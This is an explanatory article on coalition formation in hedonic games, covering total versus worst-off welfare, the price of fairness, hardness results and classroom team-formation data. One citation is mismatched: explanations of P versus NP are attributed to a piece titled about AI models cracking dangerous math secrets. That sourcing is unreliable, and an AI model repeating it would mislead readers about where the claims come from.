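# Coalition formation among agents with preferences over partners: total welfare, the worst-off agent, and computational hardness

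## What does it mean to form coalitions when agents care who their partners are?

In game theory, coalition formation is the study of how a set of agents divides into groups. The agents may be people or machines, and the groups may be project teams, pairs of flatmates or political alliances. In the models treated here, each agent belongs to exactly one group, called a coalition, and a division of the agents into coalitions is called a partition. A partition with high total welfare can be very bad for one agent, and a designer who prioritizes the worst-off agent may have to give up most of the welfare the others could have had. Much of the theory concerns how large this conflict is and how hard it is to compute a partition that is good by either measure.

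Coalitions have been central to game theory since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. For decades, though, theorists mostly asked how the members of a coalition should split the proceeds of their cooperation. According to Aziz, Brandt and Seedig's *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, they usually took the coalitions themselves as given, or assumed that a larger coalition always serves its members better, so that everybody ends up in a single "grand coalition". The assumption that larger is better fails when some agents have reason to avoid each other.

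In the model of Greenberg and Dreze's *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980), an agent's utility (a number for how well off it is) depends on the goods it consumes and on who else is in its coalition. Later work mostly dropped the goods, so that utility depends only on the coalition's members. This simpler model is called a hedonic game.

### Hedonic games and their compact forms

A hedonic game consists of a set of n agents and, for each agent, a ranking of all the coalitions that contain it. The outcome is a partition of the agents into coalitions. Each agent compares partitions only by its own coalition, so it is indifferent to how the other agents are grouped. A firm usually minds when two of its rivals merge, but a hedonic game cannot represent this preference. The agents also have no money, so one who benefits from a partition cannot compensate one who does badly. Greenberg and Dreze, whose model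 included goods, found that transfers between coalitions may be necessary to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else.

Stated in this generality, the model is unwieldy. Each agent can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions, which for 30 agents is more than 500 million, and it would have to rank them all. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, studied a much more compact version, the additively separable hedonic game. Here each agent i attaches a value vᵢ(j) to every other agent j. The value may be positive, zero or negative, and the utility of i in a coalition C is the sum of the values of its partners:

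uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j), over all j in C other than i.

An agent on its own has no partners and gets 0. For 30 agents, the whole game now fits into 870 numbers, and one can draw it as a network in which the arrow from i to j has weight vᵢ(j). The game is symmetric if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i) for every pair of agents, meaning that the two value each other equally.

The compact form cannot represent interactions between partners. If a translator is worth 5 to a team leader, a second translator of the same quality is worth another 5, even if the team needs only one. Modellers can partly correct for this with negative values. Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025), in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, describe a company in which every agent has a role, such as project manager, software engineer or marketing specialist, and a team should contain each role at most once. They model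 this by putting a large negative value between any two agents with the same role.

Fractional hedonic games, whose formal study Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2017), in *Fractional Hedonic Games*, began, divide the same sum by the size of the coalition:

uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j) / |C|.

The divisor |C| counts agent i itself, so the utility is the average value i assigns to the coalition's members, with its own value set to 0. An agent with two partners worth 1 each has an additive utility of 2 and a fractional utility of 2/3. If a stranger worth 0 joins, the additive utility stays at 2, but the fractional utility drops to 1/2. Fractional games therefore suit situations in which agents want a high proportion of friends in their coalition and prefer a small, close group to a large, loosely connected one.

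Preferences can be simplified further by having each agent only sort the others into friends and enemies. Dimitrov and colleagues proposed two ways of ranking coalitions on this basis in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games*. Under friends appreciation, an agent prefers the coalition with more friends and breaks ties in favor of fewer enemies. Under enemies aversion, it prefers the coalition with fewer enemies and breaks ties in favor of more friends. Both are additively separable games with suitably chosen values. Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio (2025) set out these values in *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* as follows.

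| Preferences | Value of a friend | Value of an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Friends appreciation | 1 | −1/n |
| Enemies aversion | 1 | −n |

An agent can have at most n − 1 enemies, so at −1/n each, they subtract less in total than the 1 that a single friend adds. If an enemy counts as −n instead, one enemy outweighs all the friends an agent could have. Some papers define friends appreciation with n for a friend and −1 for an enemy, which is the same game with every value multiplied by n.

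Elkind and colleagues give a three-agent example that shows how much the two rankings can differ. Agent 1 regards 2 as a friend, 2 regards 3 as a friend, and 3 regards 2 as a friend. Each regards the remaining agent as an enemy. If all three form one coalition, each has one friend and one enemy in it. Under friends appreciation, each gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which is better than being alone. Under enemies aversion, each gets 1 − 3 = −2 and would rather be alone. A partition is individually rational if no agent would rather be alone. Under enemies aversion, this requires every two members of a coalition to regard each other as friends, whereas friends appreciation only requires each agent with partners to have a friend among them.

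### Four agents in a line

Suppose four agents A, B, C and D stand in a line, and the game is symmetric and additively separable. A and B are worth 1 to each other, as are C and D, while B and C are worth 10 to each other. Non-adjacent pairs (A and C, A and D, B and D) are incompatible, and each member gets −20 from the other. Of the 15 possible partitions, ten put at least one incompatible pair together. Each of those ten gives at least one agent a negative utility and has a total utility of at most −18. The other five are individually rational.

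| Partition | A | B | C | D | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A,B}, {C}, {D} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| {A}, {B}, {C,D} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| {A}, {B,C}, {D} | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| {A,B}, {C,D} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Total welfare, usually called utilitarian welfare in the literature, is the sum of all agents' utilities. It is highest, at 20, when B and C work together and A and D stay alone. Minimum welfare, or egalitarian welfare in the literature, is the utility of the worst-off agent. It is highest in {A,B}, {C,D}, the only partition in which every agent gets something. Switching to this partition lowers total welfare to 4, because B and C lose 9 each while A and D gain only 1 each.

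If B and C could transfer utility, they would work together and give A and D 5 each, leaving all four agents with 5. The same partition would then maximize both total and minimum utility. In a hedonic game, agents cannot transfer utility, so choosing the partition is the only way to help A and D.

Minimum welfare is a coarse measure. It gives 0 to four of the five partitions in the table, even though {A}, {B,C}, {D} makes B and C far better off than if everyone stayed alone, and makes nobody worse off. Leximin refines it by comparing the utilities of the worst-off agents in two partitions, then those of the second worst-off if the first are equal, and so on. The partition {A,B}, {C,D} still ranks first, with utilities 1, 1, 1, 1. Next is {A}, {B,C}, {D} with 0, 0, 10, 10, then the two partitions with 0, 0, 1, 1, and last the one in which everyone is alone.

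Nash welfare is a compromise between total and minimum welfare. It is the geometric mean of the utilities, the n-th root of their product. If any agent has utility 0, the product is 0, so {A,B}, {C,D} is the only partition in the table with positive Nash welfare, which is 1. When no agent has utility 0, Nash welfare can rise if one agent gains a lot and another loses a little, even if the loser is the worst-off agent and minimum welfare therefore falls.

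Nash welfare can rank partitions wrongly when utilities are negative. In the example, pairing A with C and B with D gives every agent −20. The product of the four utilities is 160,000 and its fourth root is 20, so the worst possible pairing would rank as the best partition. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) therefore defines Nash welfare only for individually rational partitions. At least one always exists, because leaving every agent alone is individually rational. Some papers use the plain product instead of the geometric mean. Both rank partitions the same way, but the product exaggerates differences more as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents has half of what it would have in the best partition, the geometric mean is half its optimum, while the product is smaller than its optimum by a factor of 2ⁿ.

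### Can one agent's utility be compared with another's?

Adding A's utility to B's, or asking which of them is worse off, assumes that their utilities are on the same scale. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig call this assumption debatable in a footnote to their definitions. An agent's utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten leaves its ranking of coalitions unchanged but can change how the agent compares with others.

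Changing the unit in which one agent's utility is measured can reverse how total and minimum welfare rank two partitions, even though the agents' preferences stay the same. Suppose partition A gives agent X a utility of 2 and agent Y a utility of 3, while partition B gives X 5 and Y 1. B has the higher total and A the higher minimum. Restating Y's utilities in a unit a tenth of the size multiplies them by 10, so A now gives X 2 and Y 30, and B gives X 5 and Y 10. A then has the higher total and B the higher minimum. Leximin compares the minimums first, so its ranking reverses too.

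Nash welfare avoids this difficulty because rescaling one agent's utilities multiplies the product by the same factor in every partition. The products were 6 and 5 and are now 60 and 50, so the order is unchanged. Pagano and Schlenga count this among the measure's main attractions, since an agent cannot win priority over others by "naming the bigger number" when reporting its values. Nash welfare still needs a common zero point, because adding a constant to one agent's utilities can change the order. In a hedonic game, zero is the utility of being alone, and no agent can shift it by reporting different values for its partners.

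In friend-and-enemy games, every agent assigns 1 to each friend and a fixed value, the same for all agents, to each enemy, so their utilities are on a common scale by definition. This is convenient, but it assumes that one more friend benefits a sociable agent as much as a solitary one. Most results on total and minimum welfare rely on an assumption of this kind, and they are meaningful in a given application only to the extent that the assumption is reasonable there.

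### When the total and the minimum conflict

In many games a single partition has both the highest total and the highest minimum utility. This is always true when the game is additively separable, no value is negative, and any partition is allowed. Each additional partner then raises an agent's utility or leaves it unchanged, so no coalition gives an agent more than the grand coalition, which contains everyone. The grand coalition is therefore best by total, minimum, leximin and Nash welfare.

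The four agents in the line are an example of this if the −20s are replaced with 0s. In the grand coalition, A and D then get 1 each, and B and C get 11 each. The total is 24 and the minimum is 1, and no other partition has a higher total or a higher minimum. A conflict can arise only if at least one of the three conditions fails.

Incompatible agents are the most obvious source of such a conflict. In the original example, the −20s prevent B and C from working together in a coalition that also includes A and D. However, negative values do not always produce a conflict. If there are two pairs of friends and each pair cannot stand the other, putting each pair in its own coalition is best by every measure.

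Averaging can make total welfare conflict with the welfare of the worst-off agent even when no agent dislikes another. Suppose the −20s are still replaced by 0s, but the agents have fractional preferences. If B and C form a pair, they get 5 each, for a total of 10, and A and D get nothing. Letting A and D join would lower the total to 6, because they add little value but double the number of agents over which it is averaged. The best minimum, 1/2, comes from the pairs {A,B} and {C,D}, whose total is only 2.

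Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues give an even sparser example in *Welfare Maximization in Fractional Hedonic Games*, where every value is 0 or 1. Four agents are all friends with one another, and a fifth is friends with just one of them. If the four form a coalition, they get 3/4 each, for a total of 3, the highest possible, and the fifth gets 0. If the fifth agent instead pairs with its only friend and the other three stay together, the pair get 1/2 each and the three get 2/3 each, which also totals 3. Protecting the worst-off agent therefore doesn't lower the total in this game, but maximizing the total without a rule for ties may still leave an agent with 0.

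Limits on coalition size also create a conflict between total welfare and the worst-off agent. If utilities are additive, no value is negative, and coalitions have at most two agents, the four agents again face a choice between a total of 20 that leaves someone with 0 and a total of 4 that gives everyone at least 1. Rules about the number of coalitions can create the same conflict. If a manager must form exactly two teams, the highest total is 22, reached by {A,B,C}, {D} or by {B,C,D}, {A}, and the agent left alone gets nothing. Only {A,B}, {C,D} gives everyone something. An upper limit on the number of teams causes no conflict as long as no value is negative, since the grand coalition respects any such limit. If some agents are incompatible, however, an upper limit can force them into the same team.

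Real teams commonly meet several of these conditions at once. Offices have a maximum group size, some colleagues do not work well together, and attention within a team is limited roughly as averaging describes. The theory gives no reason to expect the conflict to be rare, though the share of total welfare lost to it varies enormously from game to game.

### What "NP-hard" and "approximation ratio" mean

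With four agents, one can list all 15 partitions and pick the best. Ten agents have 115,975 partitions and twenty have more than 51 trillion, so larger groups require a method that does not check every partition. The large number of partitions does not by itself rule out such a method. For example, a computer can quickly sort a thousand names alphabetically without trying every possible order.

The standard evidence that no shortcut exists comes from complexity theory. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution showing that the answer is "yes". *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*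 (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. The question "does this game have a partition with a total of at least 20?" belongs to NP because anyone given such a partition can confirm its total by addition.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Basu and Sabin report that this question was still open in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. A proof that a problem is NP-hard is therefore a practical reason to stop looking for a method that is fast and exact on every input. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of agents grows, so a program may still solve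 small games exactly, and there may be fast methods for games with special structure.

When finding the exact optimum would take too long, researchers look for fast algorithms that provably come near it, and the approximation ratio measures how near. For a given game, the welfare of the best partition is divided by the welfare of the partition the algorithm returns. The approximation ratio is the largest value of this fraction over all games of the kind being studied. A ratio of 1 means the algorithm always finds an optimal partition, and a ratio of 2 means it always achieves at least half the optimal welfare. For algorithms that make random choices, the guarantee usually refers to the average result over those choices.

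If an algorithm for maximizing total welfare returns {A,B}, {C,D} in the four-agent game, it achieves 4 where 20 was possible, so its approximation ratio is at least 5 and may be higher because of other games. If an algorithm for maximizing minimum welfare returns {A}, {B,C}, {D}, it achieves 0 where 1 was possible, so its ratio is not finite. An algorithm for minimum welfare therefore has no finite guarantee if it ever leaves even one agent with 0 when every agent could have had a positive amount.

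Many ratios in this field grow with the number of agents. A ratio of n − 1 guarantees a third of the optimum for four agents, but only about one per cent for 100. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the same algorithm may do much better on games that arise in practice. The drop from 20 to 4 in the example has a different cause. Faster computers or better algorithms might reduce a loss due to limited computation, but a designer with unlimited computing power would still have to choose between the partition with 20 and the one that gives A and D something.

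## How much total welfare is lost by protecting the worst-off agent?

The price of fairness measures this loss as the highest possible total welfare divided by the total welfare of a fair partition, which here means one with the highest minimum welfare. If several partitions tie for the highest minimum, the one with the highest total is used, so that the price includes only the loss that fairness requires. *Hedonic Seat Arrangement Problems* (Bodlaender, Hanaka and colleagues, 2020) defines the price this way for agents who care who sits next to them. In the four-agent line, the highest total is 20 and the fair partition {A,B}, {C,D} has a total of 4, so the price is 5. A price of 1 would mean that protecting the worst-off agent loses no total welfare.

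Some authors instead state the loss as a share of the highest total, so a price of 5 becomes a loss of 80 per cent, and a price of 1.25 becomes a loss of 20 per cent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), which is about dividing scarce resources, uses this convention and traces the term "price of fairness" to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. Other notions of fairness, such as maximizing Nash welfare or guaranteeing each agent a threshold based on its own preferences, have their own prices.

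### Four agents are enough for an unlimited loss

Suppose B and C are worth H to each other instead of 10. Together they produce a total of 2H. The fair partition is still {A,B}, {C,D}, with a total of 4, because every coalition containing an incompatible pair still leaves A or D with negative utility. The price of fairness is therefore 2H/4 = H/2, which is 5 for H = 10 and 500 for H = 1,000, and it has no upper limit.

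This result also holds without incompatible agents. Bodlaender and colleagues prove it with four agents, two tables for two, and no negative values. Agent 1 values 3 at x, 3 values 2 at x, 2 values 4 at x, and 4 values 1 at x. Agents 1 and 2 value each other at a smaller amount y, as do 3 and 4. All other values are 0. If 1 sits with 2 and 3 sits with 4, everyone gets y, for a total of 4y. In either of the other two seatings, one agent at each table gets x and the other gets 0, for a total of 2x. If x is 100 and y is 1, the highest total is 200, and protecting the worst-off agent reduces it to 4, a factor of 50. Every agent has a partner in all three seatings, so having a partner does not guarantee that an agent gets more than 0.

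If values are not symmetric, the ratio of the highest possible total welfare to the total when the worst-off agent is protected may not be finite. Suppose X values Y at 10 and Y values X at −1. Together, their total is 9 and the minimum is −1. Apart, each gets 0, so separating maximizes the minimum but reduces the total to 0.

This cannot happen in a symmetric additively separable game in which any partition is allowed. If an agent has negative utility, its partners lose as much from its presence as it loses from theirs, so the total rises when it leaves. The partition with the highest total therefore never gives anyone less than 0. If no partition gives everyone a positive utility, the partition with the highest total is also fair, and the price is 1.

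The loss in the four-agent line is large because B and C can gain so much more than A and D. *Tight Bounds* finds the same pattern in resource allocation, where the loss peaks when one player can gain a great deal and all the others very little. There, however, the number of players limits the loss, because the worst possible price grows roughly in proportion to that number. Four agents choosing a partition have no such limit, because the paper assumes that outcomes can be blended and measures each player's utility as a fraction of the most that player could get, and hedonic games usually lack both features.

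Both assumptions matter in the four-agent line. Suppose the agents can alternate between partitions over time, and each agent's utility is measured as a fraction of the most it can get in any individually rational partition, which is 1 for A and D and 10 for B and C. If B and C work together 9/19 of the time and the agents form {A,B}, {C,D} otherwise, each agent gets 10/19 of its maximum, or about 53 per cent. No other schedule gives all four a higher fraction. The average total is about 11.6, so the highest possible total, 20, is only about 1.7 times as large, and this ratio stays below 2 however large H is. Alternating does not help if the designer compares utilities in absolute terms, because A and D get their full 1 only if the agents form {A,B}, {C,D} all the time.

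The appropriate comparison depends on what the utilities mean. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, one can rescale utilities that only express preferences so that every player has the same maximum. This is not possible if the units have their own meaning, such as years of life patients gain from a kidney transplant or hours of airline delay.

### When the valuable pair can stay together

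Protecting the worst-off agent is much cheaper if it does not require splitting up the agents who benefit most from each other. Consider a symmetric fractional game with three agents in which P and Q are worth 10 to each other, Q and R are worth 1, and P and R are worth 0. These are the partitions in which at least one agent has a positive utility:

| Partition | P | Q | R | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
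| {P,Q}, {R} | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| {P}, {Q,R} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| {P,Q,R} | 10/3 | 11/3 | 1/3 | 22/3 | 1/3 |

The fair partition puts all three agents together. Its total is 22/3 instead of 10, so the price is 15/11, or about 1.36. If P and Q value each other at H instead of 10, with H at least 2, the price is 3H/(2H + 2), which is always below 3/2. The fair partition keeps P and Q together, and adding R lowers their utility by at most a third, because they now average over three agents instead of two.

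The limit of 3/2 comes from this particular set of relationships, and fractional games in general have no such limit. If the four agents in the line have fractional preferences and the incompatible pairs are worth 0 instead of −20, pairing B with C gives a total of H, while the fair partition {A,B}, {C,D} gives a total of 2, so protecting the worst-off agent again reduces total welfare by a factor of H/2.

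In some games the price is exactly 1. In the five-agent example by Aziz and colleagues, one partition neglects an agent and another does not, but both have a total welfare of 3. The same tie occurs with any larger group of mutual friends and one outsider who is friends with just one of them. With 100 mutual friends, total welfare is 99 whether the outsider is left alone or paired with its only friend. Pairing them raises the outsider's welfare from 0 to 0.5, lowers the friend's from 0.99 to 0.5, and lowers that of the other 99 by about 0.0001 each. The price of 1 does not show that the friend bears almost all of the loss from helping the outsider.

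### Limits when every friend counts the same

Protecting the worst-off agent can reduce total welfare by a very large factor only if some values are much larger than others. In many applications, such as assigning pupils to classes, each agent just names some friends, and its utility is the number of them in its coalition. If no permitted partition gives everyone a friend, the highest minimum utility is 0, every partition achieves it, and no welfare need be lost. Otherwise, everyone has at least one friend in the fair partition, so its total is at least n. If each agent names d friends, no partition can have a total above dn. Protecting the worst-off agent therefore reduces total welfare by at most a factor of d, which is 3 for a school that asks each pupil for three names.

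Team size also limits the price. In a team of s agents, nobody can have more than s − 1 friends, so the price is at most s − 1. For teams of different sizes, Bodlaender and colleagues show that the price is at most the average number of neighbors per agent, and that it can come within 1/4 of this bound.

Their construction is easiest to follow with 20 agents, one table for ten and five tables for two. Ten agents all like one another. The other ten form a cycle in which each likes only the next. The total is highest when the ten mutual friends sit at the large table, where each has nine friends, and the cycle is split into pairs in which one agent likes the other. This gives a total of 90 + 5 = 95, but five agents have no friend at their table. The only way to give everyone a friend is to seat the cycle at the large table and the mutual friends in pairs. Everyone then has exactly one friend,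 for a total of 20. The price, which is the ratio of the two totals, is 95/20 = 4.75, and agents like five others on average.

*How Expressive Are Friendly School Partitions?* (Minařík, Moran and Skotnica, 2022) shows that if every pupil names at least three others as friends, there are always at least two ways to divide the pupils into two classes so that everyone has a named friend in their class. An older theorem by Thomassen implies that one such division exists. It guarantees two separate loops of pupils in which each pupil names the next. The two loops go into different classes. Another pupil joins the first class if a chain of names leads from that pupil to the first loop without touching the second, and all remaining pupils join the second class.

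Lists of one or two names do not guarantee this. If six pupils stand in a circle and each names only the next, all six have to stay together, as do three pupils who each name the other two. Even with three names, the theorem does not control class sizes, so one class may be much larger than the other.

### Friendships around a circle

*On Maximizing Egalitarian Value in K-coalitional Hedonic Games* (Waxman, Kraus and Hazon, 2020) studies games in which no value is negative and the agents must form exactly k coalitions. It constructs a family of these games in which the price of fairness approaches k. In each game, n agents stand in a circle, and each values the next k agents at 1 and everyone else at 0.

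One way to split 100 agents into four coalitions is to cut the circle into four blocks of 25 neighbors. In each block, 21 agents have all four of their friends with them, and the last four have 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each block therefore has 90 friendships, for a total of 360, but its last agent has no friends there.

The fair partition instead groups every fourth agent, so agents 1, 5, 9, ..., 97 form one coalition, agents 2, 6, 10, ..., 98 form another, and so on. Each agent then has exactly one friend in its coalition, for a total of 100. No other partition into four coalitions gives everyone a friend. If every member of a coalition has a friend there, moving from friend to friend within the coalition eventually leads back to an agent already visited. This takes at least one full trip around the circle, and since each step covers at most four places, the trip passes through at least 25 agents.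 With only 100 agents, each of the four coalitions must therefore have exactly 25, and every step must cover exactly four places, as in the fair partition.

The four blocks have 3.6 times the total welfare of the partition that protects the worst-off agent. That partition gives a friend in their coalition to each of the four agents who had none, but 84 other agents go from four friends in their coalition to one. If coalitions can differ in size, leaving three neighboring agents alone and putting the other 97 together gives a total of 379, so the ratio is at least 3.79. It cannot exceed 4, because each agent has only four friends. With 1,000 agents, even the equal blocks give a ratio of 3.96.

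Waxman and colleagues conclude that the loss is unbounded, meaning that no constant limits it for every k. When values are unequal, the loss is unbounded even with two coalitions. If the four agents in the line must form exactly two teams and incompatible pairs are worth 0, the highest total is 2H + 2, while the fair partition has a total of 4. The circle is more informative about class assignment, because it shows that protecting the worst-off agent can reduce the total by nearly three quarters even when all friendships are worth the same.

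### Three schools

Waxman and colleagues also measured the loss using the real preferences of pupils at three schools. At the first, 127 pupils named three friends each, and every friend counted as 1. At the second, 146 pupils ranked up to five friends, with 5 points for the first choice, 4 for the second, and so on. At the third, 109 pupils ranked five friends, and the researchers divided the pupils into five classes. They preferred an average of 2.5 friends with at least one for everyone to an average of 3 that left a couple of pupils without any, although total welfare is 1.2 times as high in the second case.

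They used search methods that do not guarantee the best result, because the exact problem is hard. For a fixed number of classes, a fast algorithm can determine whether everyone can have at least one friend. Determining whether everyone can have at least two is NP-hard, and the paper proves that this remains true if the classes must be equal in size. The proof adds extra agents to fill up any uneven classes. This does not affect the original agents, because they do not value the extra ones.

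The researchers used KaHIP as a benchmark for the highest total. This program splits a network into parts of roughly equal size while cutting as little weight between them as possible. Cutting few friendships is the same as keeping many within classes, so KaHIP aims at the highest total and does not account for the minimum.

The first method for raising the minimum was simulated annealing. The program repeatedly moves a random pupil to another class or swaps two pupils. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, so that it does not get stuck too early. The score is nδ − m, where δ is the lowest utility of any pupil and m is the number of pupils who have that utility. Raising the minimum always improves the score, and so does reducing the number of pupils at the minimum. But the score does not reward giving another friend to a pupil who is already above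 the minimum.

The second method, LexiClimb, compares partitions by leximin. It picks two classes at random, tries moving each pupil from the first to the second, and makes the move that improves the leximin comparison most. After several rounds in a row without improvement, it restarts from another partition. At the end, it returns the best partition found. Both methods started from either random partitions or partitions made by KaHIP. Each cell below gives the total followed by the minimum.

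| Method | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaHIP alone | 320 / 0 | 1,679 / 0 | 1,318 / 4 |
| Annealing, random start | 210 / 1 | 730 / 2 | not reported |
| Annealing, KaHIP start | 303 / 1 | 1,558 / 4 | 1,280 / 6 |
| LexiClimb, random start | 235 / 1 | 1,060 / 1 | not reported |
| LexiClimb, KaHIP start | 319 / 1 | 1,630 / 4 | 1,310 / 6 |

At the first school, LexiClimb gave every pupil a friend while losing one friendship out of 320. At the second, it raised the minimum from 0 points to 4, which a pupil gets from, for example, a second-choice friend alone. The reported totals imply a loss of 2.9 per cent, but the paper's average of 11.27 points per pupil implies a total of about 1,645 and a loss of 2 per cent. At the third school, LexiClimb raised the minimum from 4 points to 6 and reduced the total by 0.6 per cent.

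The starting point mattered more than the method. From a random start, both methods produced totals at least a quarter below KaHIP's, and at the second school their minimums were also lower than when they started from KaHIP's partition. Apparently, a partition that keeps most friends together needs only a few changes to help the worst-off pupils, while a search from a random partition gets stuck at a poor one. Starting from KaHIP's partition also improved both the total and the minimum on randomly generated networks.

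These figures only estimate the price of fairness at the three schools, because KaHIP may have missed the highest total and, more importantly, nobody showed that the minimums found were the highest possible. If some partition gives every pupil at the first school two friends, that partition is the fair one, and its total could be far below 319.

The results show that guaranteeing a minimum of 1, 4 and 6 sacrifices little total welfare at these schools. No partition can give a pupil more than three friends at the first school or more than 15 points at the others, so total welfare cannot exceed 381, 2,190 and 1,635. LexiClimb's partitions therefore lose at most 16, 26 and 20 per cent of the highest attainable total. The actual losses are probably much closer to the few per cent measured against KaHIP.

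Three schools are too few to show how often a school would resemble the circle. The schools probably differ from it partly because real friends often name each other. Two pupils who name each other both have a friend in any class they share. In the circle of 100, nobody's friend names them back, and a coalition in which everyone has a friend needs at least 25 agents. Protecting the worst-off agent should therefore reduce total welfare more where preferences are mostly one-sided, for example if everyone wants to work with the same few experts.

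### Later data on teams and courses

*Two-Stage Student Team Formation in Practice* (Sun, Deng and Papageorgiou, 2026) describes how a program divided 238 engineering students, in two cohorts of 119, into teams of six, with one team of five in each cohort. Students could name up to two teammates they wanted. The program first joined students into fixed units of two or three, mainly on the basis of these requests. It then paired the units so that teams had similar average grades and no student was the only one of their gender in a team.

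Of the 143 students who named an identifiable classmate, 115 got at least one person they had asked for, and 28 got nobody, which was the worst outcome. The requests of 19 of those 28 were never considered because the program failed to read their forms. Most of these students had separated names with spaces, but the program required commas.

The researchers later compared this method with a search that places students individually and gets a fixed reward for each student with at least one requested teammate. With ten times the original search budget, it typically satisfied 60 of the 61 students whose forms the program had read in the first cohort, and all 35 in the second. The original teams had satisfied 54 and 33. But the new search rarely gave students both of the people they had named:

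| Students whose forms the program read | Original teams | Search rewarding one match |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1: at least one request met (of 61) | 54 | 60 |
| Cohort 1: both requests met (of 52) | 46 | 16 |
| Cohort 2: at least one request met (of 35) | 33 | 35 |
| Cohort 2: both requests met (of 26) | 26 | 0 |

If each requested teammate counts as 1, the total falls from 100 to about 76 in the first cohort and from 59 to about 35 in the second. The search figures are medians over repeated runs, so the sums are approximate. In the second cohort, the minimum among these students rises from 0 to 1, and the original total is about 1.7 times the new one. This is a far larger loss than at the three schools.

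Much of this loss was probably avoidable, because the search got the same reward for one requested teammate as for two, so finding the second did not improve its score. Sun and colleagues point out that rewarding double matches directly would restore the groups of three that the original method protects. A leximin comparison would also favor second matches once it could no longer improve the first ones. The price of fairness compares the highest total with the best total available at the highest minimum, so the 1.7 is not an estimate of it. The result does suggest that a rule focused only on the minimum can waste welfare, just as maximizing only the total can needlessly neglect an agent.

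Other recent data are less informative about how much welfare is lost. Dery, Grinshpoun and Khakhiashvili (2026), in *Distributed Course Allocation with Asymmetric Friendships*, asked 177 students which courses they wanted to take and with whom. The students' software agents then searched for an allocation without revealing the friendships to a central office, since one-sided friendships can be embarrassing. The researchers report high total welfare and a fair distribution of utilities, but not how much higher the total could have been without regard to fairness. Each student also takes several courses with different classmates, so the allocation does not partition the students into coalitions.

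### If agents could pay each other

Agents cannot always transfer utility. A pupil placed with all their friends, for example, cannot pass one on to a classmate who has none. When agents can transfer utility, for example as money, the price of fairness is always 1, because they can choose the partition with the highest total and split that total equally. The four agents in the line would then get 5 each.

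The conflict is then about who must pay whom. An equal split requires B and C to give half of what they produce to A and D, who contribute nothing to it. If A and D each received only 1, they would be as well off as in {A,B}, {C,D}, and B and C would each keep 9 instead of the 1 they get there.

Cooperative game theory offers several rules for dividing such proceeds. The Shapley value gives each agent the amount it adds to the total when the agents join one by one, averaged over all possible orders. The nucleolus is based on each group's complaint, which is the amount the group could earn by itself minus what its members receive. It is the division that minimizes the largest complaint, then the second largest, and so on.

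Neither the Shapley value nor the nucleolus splits the 20 equally here. A adds value only if it joins after B and before C. This happens in one of the six orders of A, B and C, and A then adds 2, so its Shapley value is 1/3. D also gets 1/3, and B and C get 9⅔ each. The nucleolus gives B and C 10 each and A and D nothing, because B and C can earn the full 20 without them. Under both rules, A and D get less than the 1 they would each get without payments if the agents split into {A,B} and {C,D}. To get more, they need a rule that requires B and C to pay them more than their contribution is worth.

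## Why is the best partition hard to find, and when does it become easy?

The price of fairness compares the partition with the highest total welfare to the one that is best for the worst-off agent. Finding either partition is NP-hard in general, even in games with very simple values. Both problems become easy for certain structures of the relationship network, but maximizing the worst-off agent's welfare remains hard for some structures that make it easy to maximize the total.

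### Inconsistent relationships make the total hard

In *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Aziz and colleagues prove that maximizing total welfare is NP-hard even when the game is symmetric and no value is 0. They observe that the problem is equivalent to correlation clustering, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard. In correlation clustering, every pair of items is labeled "similar" or "different", and the goal is to group the items so that as many pairs as possible are placed correctly, with similar pairs together and different pairs apart.

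The items become agents if pairs labeled similar value each other at 1 and pairs labeled different value each other at −1. Suppose a partition keeps together the members of p similar pairs and q different pairs. Its total welfare is 2(p − q), since both agents in a pair receive its value. If D pairs are labeled different, the partition separates D − q of them, so it agrees with p + D − q labels, which is D plus half the total welfare. D is the same for every partition, so the partition with the highest total welfare also agrees with the most labels.

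Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. It has to turn every instance of the problem already known to be hard into a game. A fast algorithm for the games would then solve the hard problem too.

The best partition is hard to find only when the labels are inconsistent. If X and Y are labeled similar, and so are Y and Z, but X and Z are labeled different, every grouping violates at least one label. In a large network, many such triples overlap, so the best label to violate in one depends on the choices made in the others.

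In a 2010 version of the paper, Aziz and colleagues use another reduction to show that the problem stays hard even when the best partition obviously has two coalitions. The reduction starts from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two sets so that the links between the sets have the highest possible total weight. Each node becomes an agent, and linked agents dislike each other by the weight of their link. All of these agents strongly like two additional agents, who strongly dislike each other. In the partition with the highest total welfare, the two additional agents are in separate coalitions and every other agent joins one of them. The total is highest when as much of the dislike as possible is between agents in different coalitions, so finding the best partition also finds a maximum cut.

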